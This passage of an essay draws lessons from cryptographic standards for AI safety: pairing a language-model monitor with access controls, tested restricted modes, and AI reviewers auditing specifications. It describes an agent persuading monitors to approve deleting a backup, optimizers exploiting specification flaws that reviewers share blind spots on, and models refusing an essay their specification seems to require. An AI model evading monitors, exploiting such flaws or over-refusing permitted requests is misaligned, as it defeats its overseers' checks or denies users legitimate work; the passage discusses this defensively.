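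An AI developer can do something similar by requiring two separate checks to approve each action. If at least one check catches every harmful action, and the agent can't tamper with the checks, no harmful action goes through. Two language models trained on similar data may accept the same excuse for deleting a backup. A better pair would be a language model that reads the agent's plan and an ordinary access control that stops the agent from deleting backups, whatever reason it gives.

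A second check also blocks some harmless actions. If each check independently blocks 2 per cent of them, the two together block about 4 per cent. A developer will be tempted to remove whichever check seems redundant, as some in the IETF want to remove elliptic curves. Before removing it, the developer could have people attack each check separately and then both together, to see how often a method that defeats one also defeats the other.

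### Planning to replace the rules

TLS has a built-in way to change algorithms. Each key-exchange method has a number, such as 513 for the middle version of ML-KEM. A browser sends a list of the numbers it supports, and the website picks one. Engineers can add a method by giving it a new number, or retire one by removing its number from the software at both ends.

Removing old methods is slow. At a workshop in 1976, Diffie and Hellman proposed a longer key for DES, but a manufacturer's representative objected that this could delay production by one to two years, and DES kept its short key. The makers of the Flame malware were still exploiting MD5 six years after researchers publicly broke it.

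The move to post-quantum cryptography is also taking years, although NIST published its main standards in 2024. According to Matishak and Martin, an executive order in June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) instead gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole move. New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Otto reports that the NSA considers the ability to replace an algorithm as important as its strength, because equipment bought today may use the same cryptography for years.

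Changing the text of an AI specification is much quicker than replacing a cipher. OpenAI has a process for modifying individual parts of the Model Spec in response to feedback and experience. It also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after finding faulty tests, much as a standards body withdraws a broken cipher. But editing a specification doesn't change a model already trained on the old version. The developer has to retrain and retest the model, and may have no way to update copies that other people run.

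Replacing a rule also discards some of the evidence in its favour. The post-quantum designs were broken at the highest rate in their first thirteen months. If new AI rules are similarly vulnerable early on, a company that rewrites its rules every few months may never get past that period. Revision is still right when someone has found a serious flaw, but the new rule needs its own audit.

Cryptographers reduce this problem by vetting replacements before they need them. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a restricted mode that the developer has already tested, such as one that lets the agent read files but not change them. If someone breaks a constraint, the developer can switch the agent to this mode while repairing it.

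Retirement dates would need adjusting for AI constraints. A fixed date suits a cipher because computing power grows fairly predictably. An audit of an AI constraint could instead expire when a new model is much better at finding loopholes than the audited one.

### AI review and shared blind spots

Mythos Preview found the attack on HAWK before anyone relied on the scheme, so no one had to migrate to another one. Anthropic expects designers to use AI this way to improve future standards, and has begun auditing other ciphers.

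The stress tests by Zhang and colleagues offer a similar method for AI specifications. Requests on which models strongly disagreed led to violations of the specification 5 to 13 times as often as other requests. A developer can therefore look for unclear rules by finding where models disagree, without knowing beforehand what is wrong. The tests mostly covered rules about a model's character, but Zhang and colleagues say the method could extend to safety rules.

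Finding these conflicts early is useful because someone has to resolve them anyway. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict, the people who rate a model's answers and the training algorithm determine which one the model follows. The model then learns from decisions that the people who wrote the specification never reviewed.

AI reviewers also miss flaws. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, the AI-assisted review found fewer flaws than the engineers did, especially among tests that accept incomplete work.

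Whether an optimizer finds a flaw that the reviewer missed depends partly on how similar the two are. Suppose a specification has 20 flaws and an AI reviewer finds 18. If the optimizer is a different model that finds half of all flaws, regardless of which ones the reviewer missed, it would on average find one of the remaining two. A copy of the reviewer with exactly the same blind spots would find neither. Shared blind spots can therefore be harmless until a better model arrives or the same model gets more time to search.

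Shared mistakes of judgment are more dangerous. If the reviewer and the optimizer misread a rule in the same way, the optimizer can violate it openly and the reviewer will approve. Looking for disagreement may not reveal the mistake either. In Zhang and colleagues' study, all five OpenAI models refused to write the essay criticising vaccines, although the Model Spec seems to require an answer. Comparing only those five models would probably have missed the problem.

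Developers can reduce this risk by using reviewers from several companies and by having people check a sample of the cases on which all the models agree. They can also measure how much a reviewer misses by planting flaws in a specification, as Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench does with computing tasks. A reviewer that finds 45 of 50 planted flaws probably misses about a tenth of similar ones. But someone has to think of a flaw before planting it, so the result is weak evidence of how often the reviewer would miss flaws that nobody has imagined.
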